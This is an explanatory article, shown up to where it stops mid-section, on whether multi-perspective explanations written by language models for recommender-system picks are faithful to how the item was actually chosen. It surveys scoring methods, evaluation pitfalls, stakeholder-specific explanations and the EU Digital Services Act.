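# Multi-perspective explanations of recommendations generated by language models and their faithfulness

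## Recommendations, their explanations and what faithfulness means

A recommender system, or recommender, picks from a large catalogue the few items that a particular person is likely to want, such as products in a shop, films on a streaming service or places on a map. Many services add a line giving a reason for the pick. Early research systems filled in templates to produce these lines. A large language model, which is a neural network that produces text one fragment (a token) at a time, can instead write a whole paragraph that gives several reasons, argues for and against the item, or addresses a shopper in one version and an engineer in another. The paragraph will usually read well, but readers can't tell from the text alone whether it has anything to do with how the system chose the item.

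*Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (Hou, Wang and Kang, 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of a shopper who has reviewed three audio products. The shopper gave five stars to a pair of headphones for their comfort, two stars to earbuds whose battery died too quickly, and five stars to a headset with a clear microphone. The system then recommends a comfortable over-ear headset with a long battery life. An obvious explanation is that the shopper likes comfort and is tired of weak batteries. That may be right, but depending on the kind of system that made the recommendation, it may also describe a calculation that never took place.

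### How a recommender arrives at an item

Most recommenders give each candidate item a score for the user at hand and show the items that score highest. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, write the general form, for a system that recommends places on a map, roughly like this:

score = f(user features, item features, user–item features, user history, context)

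The user history contains past visits in this case, and purchases, views, ratings and reviews in other systems. Context includes time and location. The function f can be any machine-learning model.

Collaborative filtering relies on other people's behaviour. In a simple version, the system finds users whose past ratings resemble the shopper's and averages the ratings they gave the new item, with more weight for the closer matches:

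predicted rating = Σ (similarity × neighbour's rating) / Σ similarity

If a neighbour with similarity 0.9 gave the headset five stars and another with similarity 0.3 gave it three, the prediction is (4.5 + 0.9) / 1.2 = 4.5. This calculation doesn't use any information about comfort or batteries. Other versions compress the table of users and items into short lists of learned numbers, one per user and one per item, and compare the lists. The numbers have no labels, so even the engineers cannot simply read a reason from them.

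Content-based filtering builds a profile of the attributes that recur in items the user liked, then looks for other items that share them. If the catalogue records padding and battery hours, comfort and battery life can directly affect the score. Many commercial systems mix the two methods.

A language model can also do the choosing itself. The developer puts the user history into the prompt, and the model generates the next item, either as a title or as a short code that stands for one catalogue entry. To rank items, Hou and colleagues average the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of each item's code:

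score(item) = (1/L) Σ log p(token ℓ | prompt, earlier tokens of the code)

where L is the length of the code. The recommended item's score minus that of its strongest competitor is the ranking margin. A factor can shift this margin without changing which item wins. A recommender of this kind can take review text as input, so the complaint about the earbuds could at least have played a part.

Speed is one reason to keep a separate recommender. Wang, Li and Chen cite a 2025 figure of about 1,250 milliseconds for GPT-5 to generate 50 words, whereas production recommenders typically must respond within dozens of milliseconds.

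### Who chooses and who explains

An auditor has to compare an explanation with the actual basis of the decision. What counts as that basis depends on how the developer has divided the work.

In one arrangement, a separate recommender chooses the item and a language model then writes a post-hoc explanation. The actual basis for the choice is the set of inputs that raised the headset's score in the recommender. The language model took no part in the decision and has only the information the developer puts in its prompt. Given the item and the shopper's reviews, it can produce the paragraph about comfort and batteries even if the recommender was a collaborative filter with no access to review text. *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Said, 2024) reviewed work up to November 2024 and observed that such models tend to justify a recommendation from the user's point of view,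 without analysing how the algorithm works.

In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) give the "basis" of a recommendation a concrete meaning. For a film recommender, they search the user history H for a set of films C whose removal pushes the top recommendation out of the top five. A language model then describes the set in a phrase such as "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s". The sets average between 10 and 21 films, depending on the search method. This spread suggests that several different sets may each be enough to undo the same recommendation, so a basis in this sense need not be unique.

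A single model can also return an item or a score together with an explanation of its own choice. The actual basis is then whatever in the prompt or the model's training moved the score. Different parts of the input can drive the score and the explanation, even though one network produces both, so the explanation may not reflect the model's actual reasons. Some developers try to tie the two together in training. ExplainRec, described in the survey *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026), adds a penalty for inconsistency between prediction and explanation. This encourages the two outputs to agree, but they can agree without having the same cause.

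In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (Cao, Dombe and colleagues, 2026), one language model both scores grocery items and explains the scores. It receives 28 features of a customer's shopping pattern for one item, such as how often and how recently the customer bought it. It returns a score between 0 and 1, the names of exactly three features, and a sentence of explanation. The actual basis for the score would be whichever of the 28 features moved it. Cao and colleagues instead test the cited features in two other rankers, by neutralising those features and measuring how much worse the rankers predict the next basket. The result shows whether the cited features help predict future purchases, and they do not present it as a full test of faithfulness.

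In the remaining arrangement, the model writes its reasoning first and then chooses. OneRec-Think, a recommender that reasons in text before it generates an item, works this way. Because the reasoning is part of the input to the choice, it can be part of the actual basis, which text written afterwards cannot be. But the shopper's full history usually remains in the prompt too, and the model can pick the headset based on past audio purchases without using the sentence about comfort. There are therefore two links to check, from the history to the stated reason and from the stated reason to the item. Hou and colleagues call a failure at either link the grounding-influence gap. In their example, the first link fails if hiding the headphone review leaves the claim about comfort as likely as before. The second fails if reversing the claim, from preferring comfort to avoiding it, barely changes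 the headset's ranking margin.

Some reasoning of this kind is not readable. *Verifiable Reasoning for LLM-based Generative Recommendation* (2026) distinguishes explicit from implicit reasoning, and its own system reasons through internal numerical states, which is fast but hard to explain. In RecPIE, a hybrid system built by Wang, Li and Chen, a language model writes one reason for and one against visiting a place, and a conventional recommender takes both texts as inputs along with the visit history.

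The basis for a recommendation can also involve more than one system. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe recommenders that put a list of valid candidates in the prompt, partly to stop the language model from inventing products. If a collaborative filter produced that list, then part of the basis for recommending the headset is whatever led the filter to include it, and the language model has no information about that.

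### Faithful, plausible, factually consistent

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports the factors that influenced the recommendation and no others. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe it as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They argue for treating it as a matter of degree because every explanation is an approximation and loses information. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes faithfulness from giving correct arguments for an answer, which does not depend on how the model decided.

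Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. An explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful (*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, 2020). Factual consistency means that the explanation's statements agree with the records on the item and the user.

An explanation can have any one of these without the other two. For example, a language model used as the recommender might misread the earbud review as praise for the battery and rank the new headset first only because of that mistake.

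The explanation "We chose this because you liked the battery in your earbuds" is faithful because it states exactly what changed the score. But it contradicts the record, and a shopper who left two stars will not believe it.

The explanation "Audio critics voted this the most comfortable headset of the year" may well convince the shopper. If there was no such vote, and the claim played no part in choosing the headset, the explanation is plausible but neither true nor faithful.

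The explanation "This headset comes in black, and you have reviewed three audio products" agrees with the records if the headset is black, but it is unpersuasive, and neither fact influenced the recommendation.

An auditor should worry most about explanations that are convincing and true but unfaithful. Under the same supposition, one example is "You value comfort and dislike batteries that run down, and this headset is comfortable and lasts a long time." It will pass a check against the catalogue and the shopper's reviews, and only a test on the recommender itself can show that it is unfaithful. The literature's terminology obscures the difference between factual consistency and faithfulness. *HELM* (2026), an evaluation framework for recommenders built on language models, defines faithfulness as accurately reflecting the rationale of the recommendation, without hallucination. However, its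 automated check compares the claimed attributes with item metadata, which tests factual consistency.

Human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that humans cannot judge whether an interpretation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the interpretation. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes that even nonfactual explanations can persuade users to accept recommendations, so it includes conditions in which the generating model cannot use truthful information about the user's preferences or the recommendation method.

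An explanation can also help its reader without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would show nothing about how the model works. Wang, Cui and colleagues warn that a heavily personalised explanation may give an unfair picture of an item without stating anything false, by dwelling on its good points and leaving out the bad ones.

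### Reviews as substitute explanations

A developer needs examples of good explanations to train a model to explain recommendations. These hardly exist, since two people can choose the same item for different reasons and the platform observes neither reason. Researchers therefore used reviews, which exist in enormous numbers and are each linked to a user, an item and usually a rating.

*On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems* (Xie, McAuley and Majumder, 2022) describes and then tests the standard approach, which trains one model on two tasks. The model learns to predict the user's rating by minimising the squared error, and to reproduce the user's review by maximising the probability of its words. The generated review then serves as the explanation of the predicted rating. Evaluation has also treated reviews as explanations. For part of its evaluation,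 *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) takes the user's review as the ground-truth reason for the purchase and counts how many of the aspects praised there appear in the explanation. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) lists the metrics used to evaluate 20 systems. Nearly all of these systems were evaluated with BLEU or ROUGE, which score word overlap with a reference text.

Word overlap with a true review is a poor measure of whether a generated explanation gives the right reason. Xie and colleagues give the example of a true review that praises a hotel for "great service" and a generated one that praises it for "great cookies". The overlap score stays high because only one word differs, but the reason is completely different. Based on their own tests, they describe the generated explanations as plausible but not faithful. Imitating reviews also produces some very odd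 explanations. Among the outputs that Sani and colleagues collected, one model's explanation for a Yelp business begins "i 'm not a big fan of the store".

A deeper problem is that the shopper had not yet reviewed the headset when the recommender scored it, so the review cannot have influenced the score. The review gives the shopper's opinion of the product, such as that the ear pads are soft and the carrying case is flimsy. Predicting that opinion may be valuable, but the recommender may still have ranked the headset first because other buyers of office headsets bought it. Sani and colleagues describe the practice as conflating a user's opinion with the system's reasoning.

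A review does not even reliably record why the user bought the item. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *REASONER*, mention someone who buys an iPhone for its brand and then writes about its high price. To ask about motives directly, they built a video platform and recruited about 3,000 people, who reported before watching which features made them want to watch, and afterwards which features satisfied them. These answers are much better evidence about users than reviews are, but they don't show why a recommender selects an item. In this study, the platform picked the videos at random, so even if a participant named Tom Cruise as the reason for watching, a faithful explanation of the recommendation would be that the video was drawn at random.

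Reviews of the recommended item can serve as a reference for factual consistency. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, break these reviews into single statements and check whether a generated explanation agrees with them, though this counts a true remark as unsupported if the reviewer didn't make it. Reviews the user wrote before the recommendation, by contrast, are part of the user history. A recommender that takes review text as input may therefore have used any of the shopper's earlier comments on the headphones, the earbuds and the microphone.

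## Choosing which perspectives an explanation should give

Once the recommender has put the over-ear headset first, the developer has to decide which reasons to show and who should see them. "Multi-perspective" can mean three things. An explanation can cite several grounds, such as the shopper's own history, the purchases of similar users, the headset's attributes, or the time and place. It can give reasons both for and against buying the headset. Or the system can write different explanations of the same recommendation for the shopper, the seller and an engineer. An explanation can have several perspectives in one sense but not the others, for example if it gives only the shopper four grounds that all favour the headset.

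Each added perspective makes an explanation longer, which readers don't necessarily want. In the user experiments of *Evaluation of the User-Centric Explanation Strategies for Interactive Recommenders*, most participants preferred simple, concise explanations to comparative ones. How much explanation people need also depends on the stakes. According to *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation*, high-risk decisions require detailed justification, purchases require an explanation of how the product matches the buyer's needs, and explanations of entertainment recommendations mainly support trust.

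A second reason is worth including when leaving it out would mislead the reader about what decided the recommendation. Arguments against the item are worth including when a bad choice would be expensive or hard to reverse. Separate explanations make sense when readers will use the recommendation for different purposes. Someone choosing a film for tonight probably needs only a one-line explanation.

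### Several grounds for one score

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4Rec*, describe a recommender built on a language model that can explain an item in three ways. For a preference-based explanation, the system converts its internal representation of the user, h, into a set of shares over aspects of the items:

p = softmax(W h + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and softmax makes the shares positive numbers that sum to one. The shopper's shares might be 0.5 for comfort, 0.3 for battery life and 0.2 for the microphone. For each aspect, the system then multiplies the user's interest in it by the probability of the item given that aspect.

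A similarity-based explanation names the items in the user history that most resemble the recommended one. The system represents each item as a list of numbers, e, and measures the resemblance of items i and j by the angle between their lists:

sim(i, j) = (e_i · e_j) / (|e_i| |e_j|)

An explanation based on similarity between items would point to a shopper's old headphones. It would not mention other shoppers with similar tastes, because they are a separate basis for explanation. A contextual explanation draws on time, location and current trends, which the system weights using learned attention.

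The system gives each type a weight, picks the template for the type with the largest weight, and passes it to the language model together with the representations of the user, the item and the context. The choice of template does not depend on how much the weights differ, so weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 lead to the same template as weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Ma and colleagues give no formula for the weights, so it is unclear whether a large weight means a large influence on the score. They evaluated the recommendations but not the explanations. Adding the explanation module raised the top-ten hit rate on a film dataset from 0.702 to 0.705, but hit rate does not measure whether explanations are faithful.

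### Why this item, and why not that one

Even when the weights are accurate, the perspective with the largest weight may be the wrong one to report. Suppose a recommender adds three scores for each item, based on its resemblance to the shopper's past items, purchases by similar users, and catalogue attributes. It recommends a headset, and the runner-up is another headset.

| | History | Similar users | Attributes | Total |
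|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended headset | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Runner-up | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Difference | 0.00 | +0.25 | −0.05 | +0.20 |

History is the largest component of the headset's score, so a system that uses the dominant type would write something like "You have bought and liked other audio products." This is a reasonable answer to "why this item?" but doesn't answer "why this one rather than the other headset?", because both score 0.40 on history. The headset leads because the similar-user scores favour it by more than its overall margin, while the attributes slightly favour the runner-up. Removing the similar-user scores would put the runner-up ahead by 0.60 to 0.55, whereas removing the history scores would leave the headset's lead unchanged at 0.20.

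History matters once other products enter the comparison. Suppose a desk lamp has a total score of 0.60, with only 0.05 from history. Without the history scores, the lamp would have 0.55 and the headset 0.50, so the shopper would see the lamp first. The shopper sees headsets because of past purchases, and this headset ranks first among them because of similar users. An explanation can give both reasons in one sentence: "You have bought audio products before, and shoppers with similar tastes chose this headset more often than the alternative."

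The arithmetic is this easy only because the part-scores add up. Some recommenders work roughly this way. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* describes decision-level fusion, in which the system makes a separate prediction from each type of input, such as text or images, and then combines the predictions, so the weight of each is visible. If a network mixes the inputs earlier, the developer has to estimate how much each contributed, and different attribution methods can give different answers. The grounds may also overlap. The shopper's past ratings determine which other users count as similar, so deleting one old purchase could change two columns of the table.

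Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, built a method for the pairwise question. They train a second network, the explainer, to estimate how much each item in the user history supports the top-ranked item T over a competitor C from further down the top ten. In their most successful version, the value of a past item is

m_T × (1 − m_C)

where m_T is its estimated support for T and m_C its estimated support for C. A past purchase that strongly supports both gets a low value, for example 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. One that supports T at 0.9 and C at only 0.1 gets 0.81. To test the result, they remove the highest-valued items from the history, a tenth of it at a time, and rerun the recommender until C overtakes T.

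They tested this on film, music and Pinterest data with two recommenders each, and their best version outperformed the other methods in five of the six combinations. It reversed the order for 77% to 92% of users, removing an average of 7 to 24 items. With one of the recommenders on the film data, it succeeded for 92% of users and removed 21 items on average, while an explainer trained only on why T was recommended succeeded for 82% and removed 30. The past items that support a film evidently differ somewhat from those that rank it above another film.

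One of their examples uses an invented user whose list has *Alien* above *Braveheart*. Removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the history reverses their order. The explainer gave much lower values to *Apollo 13*, *Mission to Mars* and *War of the Worlds*, which were also in the history. A language model given only the history and the result would probably have written that the user likes science fiction, which is plausible but doesn't distinguish between these films.

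For the remaining users, the method found no reversal. It may have missed one, since it only removes items in the order the explainer ranks them, but sometimes there may be no personal explanation to find. For example, Varasteh and colleagues note that a recommender trained on a general American audience might rank *Barbie* above the Iranian art film *A Taste of Cherry* whatever the user had watched. They suggest a non-personalised explanation for such cases. A language model instructed to personalise every explanation would have to make something up in these cases.

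Popular items in the user's history also cause problems. For one recommender on the music data, training the explainer on histories without the 15% most popular items reduced the share of users with a reversal from 87% to 24%. Many of the original explanations therefore relied on very popular items. An explanation such as "If you had not watched *Star Wars* and *Titanic*" may be correct, but few readers will learn much from it.

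### Reasons for and against

A reason against an item must include what the item is being compared with. In the table, attributes add 0.15 to the headset's score but reduce its lead over the other headset by 0.05. It is therefore faithful to say "the other headset fits your preferred features slightly better", but false to say "the features of this headset counted against it".

Some drawbacks are true and useful to the shopper but didn't affect the recommendation. For example, reviewers may complain about a flimsy carrying case when the recommender doesn't use reviews. The developer can still include the complaint, provided the text presents it as information about the product and doesn't imply that it affected the recommendation.

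If a recommender separates what raised a score from what lowered it, an explanation can take the reasons for and against a recommendation from the actual calculation. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (Schellingerhout, 2024) describes a job-matching network called OKRA that can do this. The aim is to support users' own judgement, because the project's interviews and experiments suggested that people apply their own expertise anyway and that trying to persuade them is futile. OKRA's recommendations performed well against other models, but its explanations had not yet been tested.

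### One recommendation, several readers

Job matching is a good case for separate texts because a candidate and a company must both agree to a match, often with a recruiter in between. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, interviewed two people from each group for about an hour each. They trained a matching model on data from the Chinese recruitment platform Zhaopin and showed its recommendations with three kinds of explanation: a graph of the connections between candidate and vacancy, a text that ChatGPT generated from that graph, and a bar chart of the features that mattered most. They hand-picked examples that looked sensible because they wanted reactions to the presentation, not to the quality of the model.

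The candidates wanted a short text that they could judge quickly, with salary, travel distance and minimum requirements easy to find. They found a bar chart useful only if it showed their own skills. In the graph they noticed other vacancies that seemed closer to them than the recommended one, and they wondered why the model had not recommended these instead, which is again the pairwise question.

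The recruiters also preferred text, with potential deal-breakers such as commuting time at the top. One liked a longer text because it provided things to talk about with clients, while the other thought three paragraphs of three sentences would be fine. Both wanted to check the CV and the vacancy for themselves.

The company representatives had to read the text several times to follow it. They preferred a simplified version of the graph, and they thought a bar chart could help them check that the model had ignored irrelevant details.

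These differences come largely from what each reader has to do. A candidate looks at a handful of vacancies, whereas a company may get hundreds of applicants for one post. Schellingerhout and colleagues point out that a high salary is a good reason to give a candidate but useless to the company, which would pay it to anyone it hired and needs to know about the candidate's skills and experience. They also cite research on online dating, where explanations that covered both parties' interests worked better than one-sided ones when the stakes of a decision were high. A candidate might want to read both "this company has the culture you are looking for" and "they need someone with your skills". Such a text covers both parties but is entirely favourable, so it shouldn't count as giving both sides of the argument.

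Six interviews are too few to establish what recruiters or candidates want in general, and even the two recruiters disagreed. Schellingerhout reports a follow-up with ten people from each group, who role-played with a CV or vacancy that was not their own. Candidates and recruiters again strongly preferred text, while company representatives' preferences varied more. The participants also saw random explanations, and their ratings of usefulness, transparency and trust hardly differed between these and the real ones. They chose the correct option less often with the real explanations. Asking people what they like can therefore help a developer choose a format, but it can't test faithfulness.

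In the follow-up, participants were confused when an explanation mentioned work experience that was in the database but not in the CV in front of them. An explanation should therefore cite records that its audience can see, or make clear where the information came from.

### Selection and contradiction

Texts for different readers can all be faithful if each selects from the same basis. The model in the co-design study makes this easy to see. It computes one score for the candidate's side and one for the company's side, and combines them with a harmonic mean:

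match = 2 × candidate score × company score / (candidate score + company score)

Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give a match score of 0.72. The candidate's explanation can describe what raised the 0.9, and the company's explanation can describe what raised the 0.6. The two explanations may have no sentences in common, but both describe parts of the same calculation.

This kind of selection includes only factors that influenced the recommendation, but it omits some of them, so the wording should not imply that it is complete. "The salary is one reason we suggest this job" allows for other reasons. "We suggest this job mainly because of the salary" ranks salary above every other reason, which contradicts an explanation for the company that gives relevant experience as the main reason. An auditor can compare the claims from all versions with a single record of how the system reached the decision. If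 two claims cannot both fit that record, at least one version is unfaithful, even if it suits its reader.

Omission alone can also mislead when the missing factor settled the outcome. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, distinguish the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers who supply the items, and the platform itself. If a ranking served consumers only, it would put items in the order of their predicted preferences. A ranking that serves several parties need not do so, since the platform may lift some items to be fair to providers or to sell more profitable stock. Suppose the shop had added 0.25 to the headset's score for its profit margin, and similar users had rated both headsets equally. A text about the shopper's love of comfort would then omit the only thing that put this headset first. (Recommendations for a group, such as a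 family choosing a film, raise a related problem because the users themselves differ.)

Confidentiality makes it harder to choose perspectives. Schellingerhout and colleagues note that some relevant facts may be too sensitive to include. If such a fact decided the match, the developer can state that an undisclosed factor also played a part. Giving a minor reason in its place would make an incomplete explanation false.

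### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires online platforms to explain their recommender systems, though not each individual recommendation. Platforms must set out the systems' "main parameters" in plain language in their terms and conditions and explain why they suggest certain information to users. The explanation must include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, along with any options users have to change the parameters.

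This explains the system in general. An online marketplace might state that it ranks products by past purchases, the behaviour of similar customers and product features, in that order of importance. The shopper would still not know that the behaviour of similar customers determined which of these two headsets ranked higher, and Article 27 does not require the marketplace to explain this. The Act is stricter about advertising. Article 26 requires platforms to tell each user, in real time, about each advertisement they are shown, including the main parameters that determined who would see it.

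The general disclosure can still help an auditor. If a decisive factor keeps appearing in individual explanations but is missing from the terms and conditions, either the explanations are wrong or the disclosure is incomplete. A difference in how the factors are ranked is less suspicious, because a factor that matters most across millions of recommendations may contribute nothing to one margin, as with history in the example.

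Article 27 also requires platforms that offer several ways of ranking to let users choose among them at any time through an easily accessible function. Carolan (2026) reports in *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe* that the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán opened an investigation in May 2026 into whether Facebook and Instagram comply with this requirement. The regulator is examining whether people can find and change the setting, and whether the design steers them away from a feed that does not rely on profiling. The investigation does not test whether individual explanations are true.

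### Parts of one basis and rival accounts

An explanation can give several grounds without conflict when they are parts of the same basis. History, similar users and attributes contribute 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15 to the headset's score, so a text that mentions all three is more complete than a text that mentions only one.

Other sets contain explanations that cannot all be right. For example, one explanation is that similar users put this headset ahead of the other one and its features did not, and another is the reverse. Given the scores in the table, only the first is right. Wang and colleagues likewise note that a language model can produce several plausible explanations for a person's visit to a place, not all of which reflect the actual reason.

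The two situations are easy to confuse because the sentences can look alike. Spelling out what each explanation implies about a change to the input helps to distinguish them. "Without these three films, *Alien* would have ranked lower" is compatible with the same claim about three other films, since a recommendation can have more than one basis. The claims conflict when each also rules out the influence of the other three films, for instance by calling its own films the only ones that mattered. An intervention test can then decide between them.

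A developer who asks a language model for three perspectives will usually get three, even if only one of the factors influenced the recommendation. Competing explanations shown side by side look like parts of a fuller explanation. Until a test has shown which one is right, the system can honestly suggest only why the shopper might like the product, such as "you might like this headset for its comfort or its battery life", without claiming that either was the reason for the recommendation.

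## Giving the language model the grounds for a recommendation

A developer who asks a language model to explain a separate recommender's choice can give it the user's history, a selection of reviews, the recommender's internal numbers, or a calculation of each input's contribution to the score. Some of these are much closer than others to what the recommender computed.

Suppose two shops recommend the same over-ear headset to the same shopper. One ranked it first because similar users bought it, and the other because its padding and battery life match items the shopper liked. If both shops send the language model the same prompt, it will give the same explanation, or pick one from the same range. Any specific reason it gives can then be right for at most one of the shops, and only by luck. An explanation can be reliably faithful only if the prompt changes when the reasons for the recommendation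 change.

### The user history and the item

*Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendations* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMXRec, a system of the simplest kind. Any recommender can choose the item. The language model then receives the recommended film, the titles and categories of the films the customer has watched, and the customer's age, gender and occupation. It has to give reasons why the customer "needs to watch" the recommended film. The prompt includes nothing about how the recommender scored the film, so both shops would send the same prompt.

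The prompt also contains information that the recommender never had. Luo and colleagues trained their recommenders only on records of which users interacted with which items, but gave the language model personal details and item categories as well. If an explanation says that a courtroom drama was recommended to a lawyer because of their job, the job was not an input to the recommender's score.

In *The Oracle and The Prism*, Zhang (2025) used similar inputs. A language model with 11 billion parameters (learned numbers) wrote explanations based on each user's history and the recommended item, and Zhang trained a much smaller model, Prism, to reproduce them. Prism has 140 million parameters and takes 0.19 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.6 seconds for the larger model. Thirty graduate students rated the explanations for "faithfulness" from 1 to 5. Prism scored higher than the larger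 model on both film data (4.12 against 2.92) and Yelp data about local businesses (4.06 against 2.87).

The raters saw the user's history and the explanation, and were told to use nothing else. They had no information about how a recommender had chosen the item. The rating scale defined faithfulness as factual and logical grounding in the user's history, which is a form of factual consistency.

In that sense the improvement is useful. The teacher wrote that *Back to the Future* was based on *The Wizard of Oz* and influenced by *The Phantom Menace*, which came out 14 years later. Prism described it as a 1985 science fiction film that fits the user's interest in science fiction of the 1980s. Zhang suggests that a small model lacks the capacity to copy everything its teacher writes, so it learns the common patterns and drops the stranger errors. Vagueness may also help, because an explanation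 that makes few claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Before any training on the task, the small model wrote explanations such as "Back to the Future is a great movie" and scored 3.20 on the film data, higher than the teacher.

In another test, Zhang gave Prism items selected in known ways, to imitate recommenders of different quality. For one user, *American Beauty* came from a list of the most popular films, but Prism recommended it "because it's a comedy". *Seven Samurai* was picked at random, and Prism called it a comedy about sex and relationships. Zhang considers this failure desirable because it exposes a poor recommendation, but only a reader who already knows the film would notice. Neither explanation gives the real reason for the choice, which was not in Prism's input.

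### Retrieved reviews

A language model given only titles and categories often writes bland explanations or makes up details. Reviews give it more material. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Recommendation Explanation Generation with Hierarchical Aggregation*, noted that earlier systems summarised a small random sample of reviews, because a popular item can have more reviews than fit in a prompt. Their system, REXHA, instead builds one profile for the user and one for the item by having a language model summarise the reviews in groups of four, then repeatedly summarise the summaries until one short profile remains.

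REXHA then looks for further relevant reviews, including reviews of other items. It converts each review summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In one version, it averages the lists for the user and the item, and retrieves the summaries whose lists are closest to this average. The language model receives both profiles, the retrieved summaries, and numbers from a collaborative filter.

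Sun and colleagues evaluated the text by measuring its similarity to reference explanations. On Amazon book data, the full system scored 0.440. A version with randomly sampled profiles and no retrieval scored 0.432, and adding retrieval to that version reduced its score to 0.409. The researchers think the score fell because the retrieved reviews contradicted the incomplete profiles. On Yelp data, adding retrieval to random profiles made practically no difference.

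Retrieved reviews can help an explanation agree with the record, which a developer can test by checking each statement separately. But the reviews don't make the explanation faithful to the decision, because REXHA selects reviews that resemble the user and the item, whether or not they affected the score. Both shops in the thought experiment would retrieve the same reviews. Sani and colleagues make a similar point about PRAG, an earlier retrieval system. Its explanations include details from other customers' reviews, such as a leaky shower, but these describe the customers' experiences, not the recommender's reasoning.

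REXHA's experiments also contain no recommendations to explain. The test cases are recorded interactions between a user and an item, so no recommender made a decision that the explanation could be faithful to.

### The recommender's internal numbers

XRec, the system that Ma, Ren and Huang (2024), in *XRec*, developed, brings the language model closer to the calculation. It begins with LightGCN, a collaborative filter whose list of 64 learned numbers for each user and each item is called an embedding. LightGCN treats purchases as links in a network. It repeatedly updates each user's embedding from those of the items they interacted with, and each item's embedding from those of its users. To predict whether a user will like an item, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results:

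score = e_user · e_item

If the shopper's embedding were (0.8, 0.3) and the headset's were (0.9, 0.1), the score would be 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. Nearly all of that would come from the first position, but that position has no label.

A language model can't use these numbers directly, so XRec trains an adapter to convert them into the model's internal format. The adapter consists of eight small networks and a gate that sets how much weight each one gets. XRec inserts the converted embeddings at reserved places in the prompt. It also inserts them in every layer of the language model, because a single token can lose its influence in a long prompt. Training doesn't change the language model.

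The two shops could now send different inputs, since their recommenders would have different embeddings. However, the training doesn't reward the adapter for conveying why a score was high. The training targets are short texts that GPT-3.5 wrote from the user's own review of the item, and the adapter learns whatever helps the language model reproduce them. In one example, the reviewer praised a restaurant's food and drinks but complained that the service was slow at first. GPT-3.5 wrote that the user would enjoy the food, the drinks and the "cozy atmosphere", leaving out the complaint and adding the atmosphere, which the review hadn't mentioned.

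Removing the embeddings from XRec's inner layers lowered its scores, so the embeddings affect the text and help predict what a reviewer will praise. But this doesn't show that the explanation reports what they contributed to the recommendation. XRec also scored about as well for users absent from the training data as for the others. That is useful for new customers, but it suggests that good scores don't depend much on what the collaborative filter has learned about the individual.

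A developer who uses this method should also check which recommender produced the embeddings that the adapter receives. XRec trains its own LightGCN to produce them. If the shop ranks products with a different system, the language model will receive embeddings from a recommender that didn't make the recommendation.

### Neighbours and attributes as evidence

A developer can extract facts that a person could check and give the language model those instead of unlabelled numbers. *Bridging Collaborative Filtering and Large Language Models with Dynamic Alignment, Multimodal Fusion* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system called DynMM-Explain-LLMRec. For each candidate, the system collects the items with the most similar embeddings and the attributes that received most weight when it processed the candidate's text and images. It compresses this evidence into at most 32 tokens. Unlike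 in the other systems, the language model both ranks the candidates and writes the explanation, so the evidence can also influence the choice.

The training includes a penalty intended to make the evidence matter. The stated aim is to penalise cases in which removing the evidence does not harm the recommendations. The published formula is:

loss = max(0, accuracy with evidence − accuracy without evidence − 0.05)

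This does the opposite. If the evidence raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.60, the loss is 0.15. If the evidence makes no difference, the loss is zero. Training that reduces this loss would favour useless evidence. A formula that matches the description would be:

loss = max(0, 0.05 − (accuracy with evidence − accuracy without evidence))

The loss would then be zero for useful evidence and 0.05 for useless evidence. The published version may be a misprint, but anyone who copies it will train the wrong behaviour.

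Even the corrected penalty would only encourage the model to use the evidence when ranking, so the model could still rank the headset by its neighbours and then write about its colour. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of the evidence's influence, because evidence can change which item is ranked first without making the recommendations better on average.

Another problem is that the formula selects neighbours by their similarity to the candidate item, and the system stores them once per item, so every user who receives a given item gets the same neighbours. The example explanation for *The Martian* tells the user that their recent viewing resembles that of people who also watched it, but nothing in the evidence, as defined, describes similar people.

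With the evidence added, the correct film appeared in the top ten in 63.4% of cases, up from 62.9% without it. Ma, Liu and colleagues' measures include a faithfulness score based on altering the evidence, but they publish no results for it.

### What a SHAP attribution means

To explain a score faithfully, the language model needs information about which inputs produced it. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a widely used way to calculate this. It uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together, treating the inputs as the players and the change in the score as the payoff.

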